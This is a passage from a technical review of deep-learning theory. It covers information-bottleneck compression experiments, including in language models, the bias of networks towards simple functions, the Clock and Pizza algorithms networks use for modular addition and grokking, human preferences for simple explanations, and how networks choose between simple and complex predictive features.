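In their most useful experiment for understanding abstraction, a linear network received 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the right answer. The hidden layer's information about the other 70 rose at first and then fell, as the network learned to ignore them while learning the task. The layer's information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly, so its total information showed no compression phase.

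This result shows that a layer can become more selective while carrying more bits overall. The information plane doesn't separate these two changes, so a rising total doesn't mean the network has failed to form an abstraction. The network lost information about those 70 inputs because the answers didn't depend on them.

### Making the lost information real

In a public exchange during peer review, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics didn't know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck* that the critics tried two more estimators and still didn't find the phases, while another group found them in the same example with a new estimator. Better estimators couldn't settle the disagreement, because the mutual information was infinite or constant unless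 someone chose how to add noise to the activations or round them.

Goldfeld and colleagues changed the networks instead. They added random noise to the output of every hidden unit, during training as well as measurement, so that small differences between states were really lost to later layers. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy stress the contrast with earlier work, in which binning or noise was only part of the measurement. On MNIST, a network with a little noise made about 50 errors on the test images, the same as one without noise, and its layers represented the digits in a similar way. Results from slightly noisy networks therefore probably apply to ordinary ones. (Much more noise was ruinous, raising the number of errors to about 2,200.)

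Compression did occur in a noisy tanh network trained on the original 12-digit task. In one layer, information about the input rose for 28 epochs while the states for different inputs moved apart. Around epoch 80, the states began to gather into clusters, mostly of inputs with the same label, and the information fell. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that clustering drives compression, and that the binned estimates in earlier studies had measured clustering.

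They then added a penalty that prevented the weight growth that drives tanh units to their limits. The clusters didn't form and compression almost disappeared, yet accuracy on new examples was slightly higher, at 98% against 97%. The loss on new examples didn't rise in this network, but in the network without the penalty it started to rise after about 3,200 epochs, while two layers were still compressing. This is a better test than comparing unrelated networks, since the two had the same task and architecture. It doesn't isolate compression, though, because the penalty could have helped generalisation in some other way.

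Their results also show, contrary to Saxe and colleagues, that a linear network can compress, as can a small network with leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. An activation function that levels off at both ends makes compression likely, but inputs can also cluster because a layer maps them onto fewer dimensions. Saxe and colleagues gave their linear networks random inputs that varied equally in every direction and so had less structure.

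Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, found compression with ReLU in much larger layers, of up to 1,000 units. They used a formula from statistical physics that gives the entropy of very wide layers if the weights stay close to random in a particular sense. To ensure this, they let training adjust only part of each weight matrix. They generated each input of 500 numbers from 100 underlying numbers, and the label depended only on whether the first of those 100 was positive.

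After a short rise at most, information about the input fell in every hidden layer, both with ReLU and with a simplified tanh. Both networks classified more than 99% of new examples correctly. But in the second, two layers went through an initial phase without compression, and there was no corresponding delay in generalisation. Gabrié and colleagues described the link between the two as elusive. Their linear networks, trained on a different task, generalised well while information rose throughout. (They too assumed a small amount of noise that the networks did not contain, so their measurements depend partly on that choice.)

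Lorenzen and colleagues avoided assuming noise in another way, by training networks in which each unit can output only 256 different values. Any information lost through this rounding is lost to the network itself. Engineers use the same technique to run networks on phones. On the original task, Lorenzen and colleagues could use all 4,096 inputs, so they calculated the mutual information exactly.

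The output layer and the last hidden layer compressed in tanh networks, but only the output layer did in ReLU networks. The original result was therefore not just an artefact of binning, though the critics were right that it isn't general. On MNIST, a ReLU network that passed all its information through a layer of two units did compress slightly, but its accuracy was only about 90%. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers kept essentially all the information about which image was the input. This agrees with the evidence from reversible networks.

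### Binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, measured hidden units that output only 0 or 1, the most extreme form of rounding. A layer of 10 such units has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. The information is finite and is a property of the network, but researchers still have to estimate how often each state occurs from a limited number of examples.

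It is hard to estimate how much information a layer retains from a limited number of examples. Suppose a layer has 20 binary units, and so about a million possible states, and a researcher has 1,000 images. Every image could easily produce a different state. The estimate would then be log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even if the true figure were 20. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that 10,000 test images are enough for a layer of about ten binary units, and 800 examples for about seven. For larger layers, the estimate increasingly reflects the size of the dataset instead of what the layer does.

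They apply this criticism to Lorenzen and colleagues. A layer of eight units with 256 values each has about 10¹⁹ possible states and would need around 10³⁵ examples. This is a serious problem for the MNIST results, because the test images are a sample of all possible digits. It doesn't seem to affect the 12-digit task, because the 4,096 patterns are all the possible inputs, so nothing needs to be estimated.

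Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets: the 12-digit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. They kept mostly to layers narrow enough to measure, varied the architecture and the strength of weight decay, and trained each network for 3,000 epochs. They defined compression as the fraction by which a layer's information about the input fell from its peak to its average over the last 50 epochs.

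All the experiments showed some compression, and in a large majority the layer's information about the input fell by at least 25%. This definition of compression is generous, since it counts any layer whose information ends below its peak. In the plotted examples, the peak came in the first epoch, so there was no sign of the early rise described in the original theory. One network trained on CIFAR-10 compressed before it had learned much about the labels, which reverses the order of the theory's two phases.

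Compression had no consistent relation to accuracy. For each architecture and layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the information a layer kept about the input at the end of training and the network's accuracy on new examples. If compression helps, this should be negative. Of the 19 correlations they report, 4 were significantly negative, 12 were significantly positive and 3 were not significant. They ranged from −0.76 for one architecture on MNIST to 0.86 for another on FashionMNIST. (Two of the positive ones come from layers slightly too wide for a reliable estimate.)

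Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information by dropping irrelevant detail or by becoming useless. Strong weight decay can make a layer useless because the network no longer fits the task. In some architectures, however, stronger weight decay increased the information in the layer's activations, even though the penalty is supposed to favour simple solutions in the weights. Nothnagel and Geiger found this surprising and could not explain it.

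By the end of training, the last hidden layer of one of their MNIST networks held only slightly more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about the input, yet the network still classified 96.8% of new images correctly. The layer's states had apparently collapsed to little more than ten patterns, one for each digit. This abstraction is very efficient and matches the categories humans use, but people had supplied those categories as labels.

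In 2025, some theorists tried to repair the two-phase theory. One approach starts from neural collapse, in which the final hidden states for each class shrink towards a single point after the network fits its training data. This approach matches the evidence on clustering well, though it ties compression even more closely to the labels. Another approach, a generalised information bottleneck, replaces the usual measure with one based on synergy, the information that features carry only in combination. A new measure might well restore a compression phase in ReLU networks, but theorists would then have to show that this phase predicts something about generalisation or about which categories a network forms.

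### Two phases in language models

All these networks were small, and most learned from labels. Language models learn by predicting text instead. Conklin and colleagues measured information in models with billions of weights, where sorting every unit's output into bins would take far too much memory.

Their soft-entropy estimator works on the state that a layer produces for each token (a word or piece of a word):

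1. Scale the state to length 1, which keeps its direction and drops its size.
2. Pick 100 reference directions at random, and calculate how closely the state points towards each.
3. Convert these similarities into 100 shares that add up to 1, with more going to the closer directions.
4. Average the shares over all tokens in the sample, calculate the entropy of the result, and divide by log 100 so that it lies between 0 and 1.
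5. Average this over all the layers.

Conklin and colleagues then repeat the calculation using only the states for one token, such as "dog", to get the entropy that remains once the token is known. They average this entropy over tokens, weighted by how common each token is, and subtract the average from the overall entropy. The result is I(X;Z), which they call complexity. They calculate I(Y;Z), which they call expressivity, in the same way using the text that follows.

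Strictly, X should be all the text up to that point and Y all the text after it. But most long passages occur only once, so one cannot estimate how the states vary for a given passage. Conklin and colleagues therefore use a form of back-off, an old language-modelling technique that replaces a long context with its last few tokens. They use windows of one to four tokens on each side and consider the four-token results less reliable.

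They used 10,000 samples of web text to apply this to OLMo2, a family of models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. In the model with 7 billion weights (7B), complexity and expressivity both rose early in training. Then, as the improvement in its predictions began to level off, complexity fell. With one-token windows, expressivity stayed about the same, as the two-phase theory predicts. The 32B model behaved similarly. The 1B model went through the first phase but not the second. Its ratio of expressivity to complexity oscillated and slowly got worse.

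Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of weights to compress data as complex as web text. Results from other models make this less clear. SmolLM2 1.7B resembled the small OLMo2 model. In the Pythia family, the 1.4B model followed the two phases, while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's training set, which was only about 7.5% as large as OLMo2 1B's. That is plausible, but it would mean that the amount of data matters as well as the number of weights, and we can't tell from a few model families how the two combine.

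They also compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Using one-token windows, the rank correlations with average score were:

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Complexity, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Expressivity, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Optimality, I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z) | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

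The last measure uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred by raters and one rejected. It measures how much information a model's states contain about whether the model is processing a preferred or a rejected answer.

### How much the language-model results can show

Conklin and colleagues conclude that language models approach optimal compression, but their evidence that the compression is near optimal is weaker than their evidence that it occurs. They could not compute the true curve of best codes for large vocabularies, so they instead used the straight line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z), on which every bit about the input provides a full bit about what follows. They acknowledge that the true curve can lie below this line.

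The difference can be large when the input only partly predicts the outcome. In the berry example, no code gives more than 0.4 bits about illness for each bit about the kind of berry, so even a perfect code would have an "optimality" of at most 0.4. The last few words of a text also only partly predict the next few, so a model far from the line could be close to the best possible code. The ratio is better understood as a measure of efficiency for comparing models on the same text than as a distance from an optimum.

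Back-off causes another problem, because the line is an upper limit only if X contains all the information the state has about the following text. A model's state reflects the entire preceding passage, so when X is just the last token, the state can contain information about what follows that X does not, and the ratio could in principle exceed 1. Some of the four-token estimates do cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

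The longer windows don't fit the two-phase theory quite as neatly either. With three or four tokens, expressivity falls along with complexity in the second phase. Conklin and colleagues think this is because a language model's input and output are both text, so it is hard to compress one without the other. But the model's predictions were still slowly improving while its measured information about the text it was predicting declined, so the measure must be missing some of what the model uses to predict.

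The estimator is coarse because it ignores the length of each state and describes directions in a space of thousands of dimensions by their similarity to 100 random ones. The main pattern in the 7B model doesn't seem to depend on these details, since it was the same with 50 reference directions and on two other collections of text. Averaging over layers is a more serious limitation for studying abstractions, because early layers could be adding distinctions while later ones remove them, and the average would show only the net change. The average also doesn't show whether the model has merged two synonyms, two grammatical forms or two kinds of promise.

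The 47 models used for the correlations differ in many ways besides compression. Developers with more computing power, cleaner data and better training methods may produce models that score well and have efficient representations, without either causing the other. Conklin and colleagues checked the effect of the number of weights, but not of these other differences. Models from the same family also share much of their design, so there are fewer than 47 independent cases. Even at face value, a rank correlation of 0.52 means optimality accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the models' ranking. Shani and colleagues, who compared the categories of language models with those of people, found that efficiency did not predict capability.

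Preference information predicted scores better than optimality did. But raters often preferred answers that were more accurate or more relevant, so a model whose states separate good answers from bad ones may just be better at answering questions correctly. This makes it hard to tell whether the kind of information a model keeps matters more than the amount. Conklin and colleagues say that both matter.

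The exception was a benchmark of following precise instructions, such as keeping to a word count. Optimality had almost no correlation with scores on it (0.07), whereas preference information had a correlation of 0.39. In the Llama family, further training to make models more helpful after they had learned to predict text increased preference information and hardly changed complexity. The Gemma family showed this consistently only in its most recent version. So in Llama at least, the further training changed which distinctions the model kept but left the number of bits about the same.

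## Experiments on which functions networks find simple

To find out which rules networks favour, researchers have to compare whole functions from inputs to outputs, because they can't tell how simple a network's rule is from the number of bits in its hidden layers.

### Drawing weights at random

Every setting of a network's weights produces some function, and many settings produce the same one. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this correspondence the parameter-function map. Suppose a single unit takes an input x, either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can produce four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input and reverse the input. If w and b are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 before any training, each constant function comes up 3/8 of the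 time and each of the other two 1/8 of the time, so the constant functions fill three quarters of the weight space.

Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same with a network that had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes/no output. The seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew random weights up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function came up.

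A function's probability was close to 1/(89 × its rank), so the most common function came up about 1% of the time. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. Extrapolating the formula to the rarest functions gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, although even 10 billion draws can reveal only about the first ten.

They measured a function's complexity K by how far its list of answers can be compressed by reusing earlier stretches of it, the idea behind zip files. All the common functions had low complexity. This fits a theoretical ceiling,

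P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function f. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the ceiling by the same factor. (A function can still be simple and rare, because the formula sets no minimum.)

Other measures of complexity gave similar results, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function and the function's sensitivity. Sensitivity is the number of inputs that would change the answer if flipped. But these measures can disagree. The question "is the number of 1s odd?" takes one line to state, yet its sensitivity is as high as possible because flipping any input reverses the answer. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider it an open question which measure best captures the regularities of the real world.

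### Separating the network from its training

Random weights differ greatly from trained ones, and most networks have a similar bias towards simplicity, so it is hard to tell whether this bias makes them generalise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by using tanh networks, whose bias towards simplicity weakens as the initial weights get larger. They compared two networks with ten layers of 40 units each. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 in one network and 8 in the other.

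They trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one of these at random does no better than guessing on the test half. When the target function was simple, the small-weight network made far fewer errors than the large-weight one. It typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the large-weight network learned a more complex one. The difference in errors shrank as the target became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets.

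The large-weight network was still biased towards simplicity, and its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the larger number of complex functions, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it falls only as 2^(−0.5K), functions with a complexity of 100 bits are together about 34 million (2²⁵) times as likely as those with 50 bits. In the small-weight network, the two effects nearly cancelled.

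To separate the effect of the architecture from that of training, Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule. Averaged over training sets of m examples, the probability of ending up with a function f should be roughly proportional to

P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m.

P(f) is the prior, the probability that random weights produce f. The other factor is the probability that f fits the training set even though it gets a share ε(f) of all inputs wrong. For example, a function that gets 10% of inputs wrong has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. The prior depends on the network and the other factor on the data, but neither involves gradient descent.

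This calculation predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, for both networks and for several targets and training-set sizes. Training therefore behaved much like drawing random weights until some fit the data. The test is coarse because the calculation groups functions by complexity and estimates the second factor from only the five most accurate functions in each group.

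This is fairly direct evidence that a pressure towards simplicity selects what a network learns, because Mingard and colleagues varied that pressure while keeping the data and architecture the same. Larger initial weights also change how signals pass through a network, though, so the simplicity pressure wasn't the only difference. Networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also did worse with larger initial weights, but they were too big for the full calculation.

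Training can add its own bias. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that when weights start small, the network's features cluster around a few directions early in training. Mingard and colleagues accept that gradient descent probably matters for learning features. Their results concern which function a network computes, and two networks can compute the same function using different internal abstractions.

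### Changing what counts as simple

The bias also depends on the activation function. *Neural Redshift* traced much of it to ReLU. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues then looked for activation functions better suited to particular tasks. They represented each activation function as about 50 points joined by straight lines, with adjustable heights. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights each time, with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve performance on held-out examples. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples.

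For image classification, the learned curves were hardly better than ReLU. A search that started from ReLU ended very close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. A search that started from a flat line produced wavelets, which look nothing like ReLU but worked equally well.

The learned curves did better on four other kinds of task:

- **Regression.** The networks saw the same images but had to output the class as a number, such as 3.0 for a handwritten 3. ReLU networks were much less accurate at this than at classification. The learned curves improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
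- **Tables of data.** On 16 datasets, ReLU networks were generally worse than decision trees, and learned curves closed the gap. In such data, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Some of the datasets still favoured low complexity.
- **Shortcuts.** Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network used only the digit. A different activation function shifted it towards the photograph, but with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digit.
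- **Arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks.** On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned curve converged about ten times faster. A single curve learned from 22 algorithmic tasks scored 61.5% on average, against 19.9% for ReLU, on a scale based on accuracy and speed.

An activation function fitted to a task can be expected to do better on it, so the more important result is that changing this one component altered which of two features a network used. The activation function seems to act as part of the network's description language, and the invariance theorem leaves the choice of language open. However, complexity doesn't fully explain accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy even when they computed equally complex functions by this measure.

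The curves learned for modular addition looked like sine waves whose frequency depended on the modulus. Ordinary networks construct sine waves during training, even though none are built in.

### How a network adds on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. A person would probably add the numbers and subtract the modulus if the total is too large. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out from its weights that it used another method:

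1. Place each number n on a circle at an angle of 360° × kn/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. Add the angles for the inputs a and b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Score each possible answer c by the cosine of 360° × k(a + b − c)/113, which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.
4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the scores and choose the highest.

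The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Suppose it has to add 60 and 70, which makes 130, or 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, 60 is at 156.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°, the position of 17. Giving all five frequencies equal weight, the scores for the correct answer and two wrong ones are:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
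|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, consecutive numbers are 44.6° apart, so eight steps make almost a full turn and 25 lands next to 17. This makes 17 and 25 hard to distinguish using that frequency alone, but frequencies 35 and 52 separate them.

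Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

### Grokking and weight decay

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Before it learned this method, it quickly memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Alethea Power and others first reported this delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022.

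Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network relied on its five frequencies and found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the circular method, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low because the memorised answers remained. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed these answers and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

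Both methods solve the training pairs, but the circular method does so with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or other regularisation it didn't happen. This is one of the clearest cases of compression pressure selecting between two solutions to the same task on the same data.

Later papers support a central role for weight decay but differ on the details. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between memorising and generalising circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that weight decay prunes unneeded frequencies from a rough version of the circular solution. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) finds that weight decay acts as a threshold for the wave structure to form at all. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists several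 other explanations of grokking, including a change in how strongly training alters a network's features.

The delay in grokking disappeared when Nanda and colleagues provided enough training data, and almost disappeared when Teney and colleagues used sine-like activation functions. Teney and colleagues attribute grokking to a mismatch between the task and the architecture's biases. Weight decay may therefore matter most when the architecture doesn't easily produce the general solution.

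People don't normally add by the circular method, and few would think of 17 and 25 as neighbours, so the network's internal abstractions are unfamiliar. But it gives the same answers as a person for essentially all the pairs that exist, so its concept of a sum modulo 113 matches ours on those cases. The experiment can't show whether unfamiliar abstractions lead to unfamiliar judgements, because this task has no cases outside the original range on which the network's concept and ours could differ.

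### Other algorithms for the same sum

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that a small change in architecture led networks to learn a different algorithm. The paper calls the method above the Clock. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on both inputs, which a transformer can do through attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of the input contributes. When attention was fixed so that every part contributed equally, networks trained on addition modulo 59 learned a method the paper calls the Pizza.

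The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 11 and 7 all add up to 6. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 3 and the midpoint of the third lies towards 9, so all three are on the line through 3 and 9. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by detecting which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute, instead of multiplication.

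This method has trouble with opposite numbers because they average to the centre of the circle. For example, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7 but a different sum. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network a single circle, it got 32.8% of answers right, compared with 91.4% with three. A Clock network got 100% right with three circles.

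The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(180° × k(a − b)/59)|, which is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. For each of three circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then tested a range of settings between fixed and normal attention. As attention got closer to normal, the networks switched sharply from mostly learning the Pizza algorithm to mostly learning the Clock. Wider networks switched only when attention was closer to normal. All these networks learned the same task perfectly, so the task and the pressure for accuracy didn't determine which algorithm they learned.

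Many networks learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular representations. Others arranged numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. By contrast, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circles a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The strict test may explain some of the difference, since a slightly distorted circle would fail it.

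*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like these. Instead, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are nearly equivalent at that frequency, such as 17 and 25 at frequency 14, and the network combines the groups.

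Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They confirmed this for Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks that have either more than one hidden layer or trainable representations of the numbers. Simple networks with one hidden layer and fixed representations learn every available frequency, which is about half the modulus. So even if the general strategy is universal, the architecture affects how many frequencies the solution uses. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds a common structure in the outputs of these networks, but it covers only modular addition.

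Periodic features also appear in image generators. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained one on sums presented as pictures, and it too grokked the task using these features. They probably recur across such different systems largely because modular addition is periodic by definition.

A network's simple solution can look complicated in the wrong description language, as happened with modular multiplication. Researchers had found that networks trained on this task used waves of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they found this because they had arranged the numbers in the usual order. Writing each number as a power of a suitable base turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. When the numbers are arranged by exponent,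 the network's representation needs only a few frequencies.

### Do people have the same bias?

*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu et al., 2025) measured how strongly people favour simple explanations. Participants saw ten dots and two shapes, and decided which shape the dots came from. The instructions compared the dots to seeds scattered by a flower in one of two flower beds.

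Suppose one bed is a single point and the other is a line, and the seeds are centred midway between them. The point is the better guess, because a flower on the line could have been in many places that would have put the seeds elsewhere. An ideal reasoner averages over every place on the line, which penalises flexible explanations. Someone who considers only the nearest place in each bed would have no preference.

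Four versions of the task tested different kinds of flexibility, with about 50 participants in each. Piasini and colleagues then gave the same tasks to 201 new people, but asked them which shape was closer to the centre of the dots, a question to which flexibility is irrelevant. On their scale, 0 means no preference for simplicity and 1 is the ideal preference for the original question:

| Source of flexibility | "Which shape did the dots come from?" | "Which shape is closer?" |
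|---|---|---|
| More dimensions | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Best fit at an edge of the shape | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Greater size | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Curvature near the best fit | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People preferred simpler shapes even when this made their answers worse. Piasini and colleagues also trained 50 neural networks on each question. The networks trained to find the source had a close to ideal preference for simpler shapes, while those trained to find the closer shape had almost no preference.

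These results do not show that networks lack a bias towards simplicity. The networks were trained extensively on the correct answers to one question, whereas the people had a short practice session and a lifetime of other experience. A bias towards simple functions has the most effect when the data do not determine the answer, and here the training data largely did. The study also measures a preference for less flexible explanations, which is different from a preference for functions with short descriptions.

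People and networks look more alike when researchers compare them during learning. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 87 people learn to sort eight cartoon bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs. A rule based on one feature, such as "short wings are good", worked for most but not all of the bees. Both people and small ReLU networks trained from scratch first learned the bees that fitted such rules and later the exceptions. In both, the sensitivity of the rule they were using rose as they learned.

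The early rules also seemed to affect how people dealt with new cases. When Rubruck and colleagues hid one feature of each bee, people tended to rely on the same feature as they had during learning, although this analysis included only 20 participants. But the networks received wing length, body pattern and leg number as three separate inputs, so they didn't have to discover these features. The experiment shows that people and networks learn simple rules first when they work with the same features, but leaves open whether they would find the same features in pictures of bees.

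## Experiments on which feature wins when several would do

A photograph of a bee shows its wings, pattern and legs, but also other features, such as the colour of the flower behind it. If two features both predict the label, the training data don't determine which one a network will use. To find out which one it uses, researchers build datasets whose useful features they know, train a network, and then scramble one feature at a time.

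Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used inputs with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. One feature was simple. Its value was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated the classes. The other 49 each had five alternating bands of the two classes, which take four cuts to separate.

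To see which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label but keeps the same overall mix of values. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features at once didn't change the networks' answers or confidence. The result was the same for three types of network, and even with 249 banded features and one simple one. The networks were able to learn the banded features, and did so with 100% accuracy when Shah and colleagues removed the simple one.

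Shah and colleagues also joined handwritten digits to photographs, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* reports that networks also relied mainly on the digits when there were ten digits and ten kinds of photograph.

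Networks sometimes prefer the simple feature even when it is less accurate. In another test, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of examples, which capped its accuracy at 95%. The alternatives had seven bands each and still predicted the answer perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on new examples and fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help. Accuracy on the training examples was at least 98%, so the networks had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that covered them.

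These datasets are artificial because features are hard to define in natural photographs, which aren't divided into a simple half and a complex half. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, so researchers use data in which the features are easy to define.

### How much data a complex feature needs

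Learning a simple rule and memorising its exceptions can be a good way to compress a small dataset. It is a bad way to compress a large one, because the list of exceptions keeps growing. Marty and colleagues turn this trade-off into a prediction about which feature a network will use. In their theory, the learner picks the model p that minimises

L(p) + N · E[D(p\*, p)],

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to state the model and N is the number of training examples. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's label probabilities from the true ones, p\*, and E[D] is its average over inputs, or the excess cost in bits per example.

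Suppose a simple feature has model cost L₁ and excess cost d₁, while a complex feature has a higher model cost L₂ but a lower excess cost d₂. The totals are equal when L₁ + Nd₁ = L₂ + Nd₂, which gives the crossover point

N\* = (L₂ − L₁) / (d₁ − d₂).

If the complex feature takes 500 extra bits to state and saves 0.04 bits per example, N\* is 500/0.04 = 12,500 examples. The complex feature wins only when there are more examples than that. Doubling the saving per example would halve N\*.

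When both features predict the label perfectly, the complex one gives no extra compression, so no amount of data of the same kind would favour it. The theory therefore predicts that networks will keep ignoring the cars and trucks however many pictures they see.

To apply the formula, Marty and colleagues had to measure the model cost L. Like Yang and colleagues, they used the prequential code and subtracted the bits that the finished network would need for the same labels:

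L(p_N) ≈ Σ [log₂ p_N(yᵢ|xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ|xᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the network trained on the examples before the i-th and p_N is the finished network. The cost is the area between the learning curve and its final level. For example, if a network wastes 0.6 bits per example over the first 1,000 examples, 0.1 bits over the next 2,000 and nothing after that, its model cost is 600 + 200 = 800 bits. To find the cost of a single feature, they shuffled all the others before training.

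This helps explain the result with the unreliable simple feature. That feature wastes 1 bit on a tenth of the examples, or 0.1 bits per example. If a banded feature takes n examples to learn, and the network wastes about 1 bit on each until then, its model cost is about n bits and N\* is about 10n. Shah and colleagues checked that they had enough data for a network to learn the banded features alone, but that amount may still have been well below N\*.

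### The coloured-digit experiment

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. They coloured every digit red or green and took the images from two environments, one where red went with high digits and one where it went with low digits. In some experiments, the last column of pixels also contained a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels drawn from a set specific to the image's environment. A network that had memorised the patterns could identify which environment an image came from, and therefore whether its colour indicated a high or low digit.

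They ran two main tests:

| | Colour against shape | Shape against watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler rule | Use the colour | Use the digit's shape |
| How often it can be right | 75% | 85% |
| Bits it wastes per example | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| More complex rule | Use the digit's shape | Memorise 100 watermarks and use them with the colour |
| How often it can be right | 100% | 100% |

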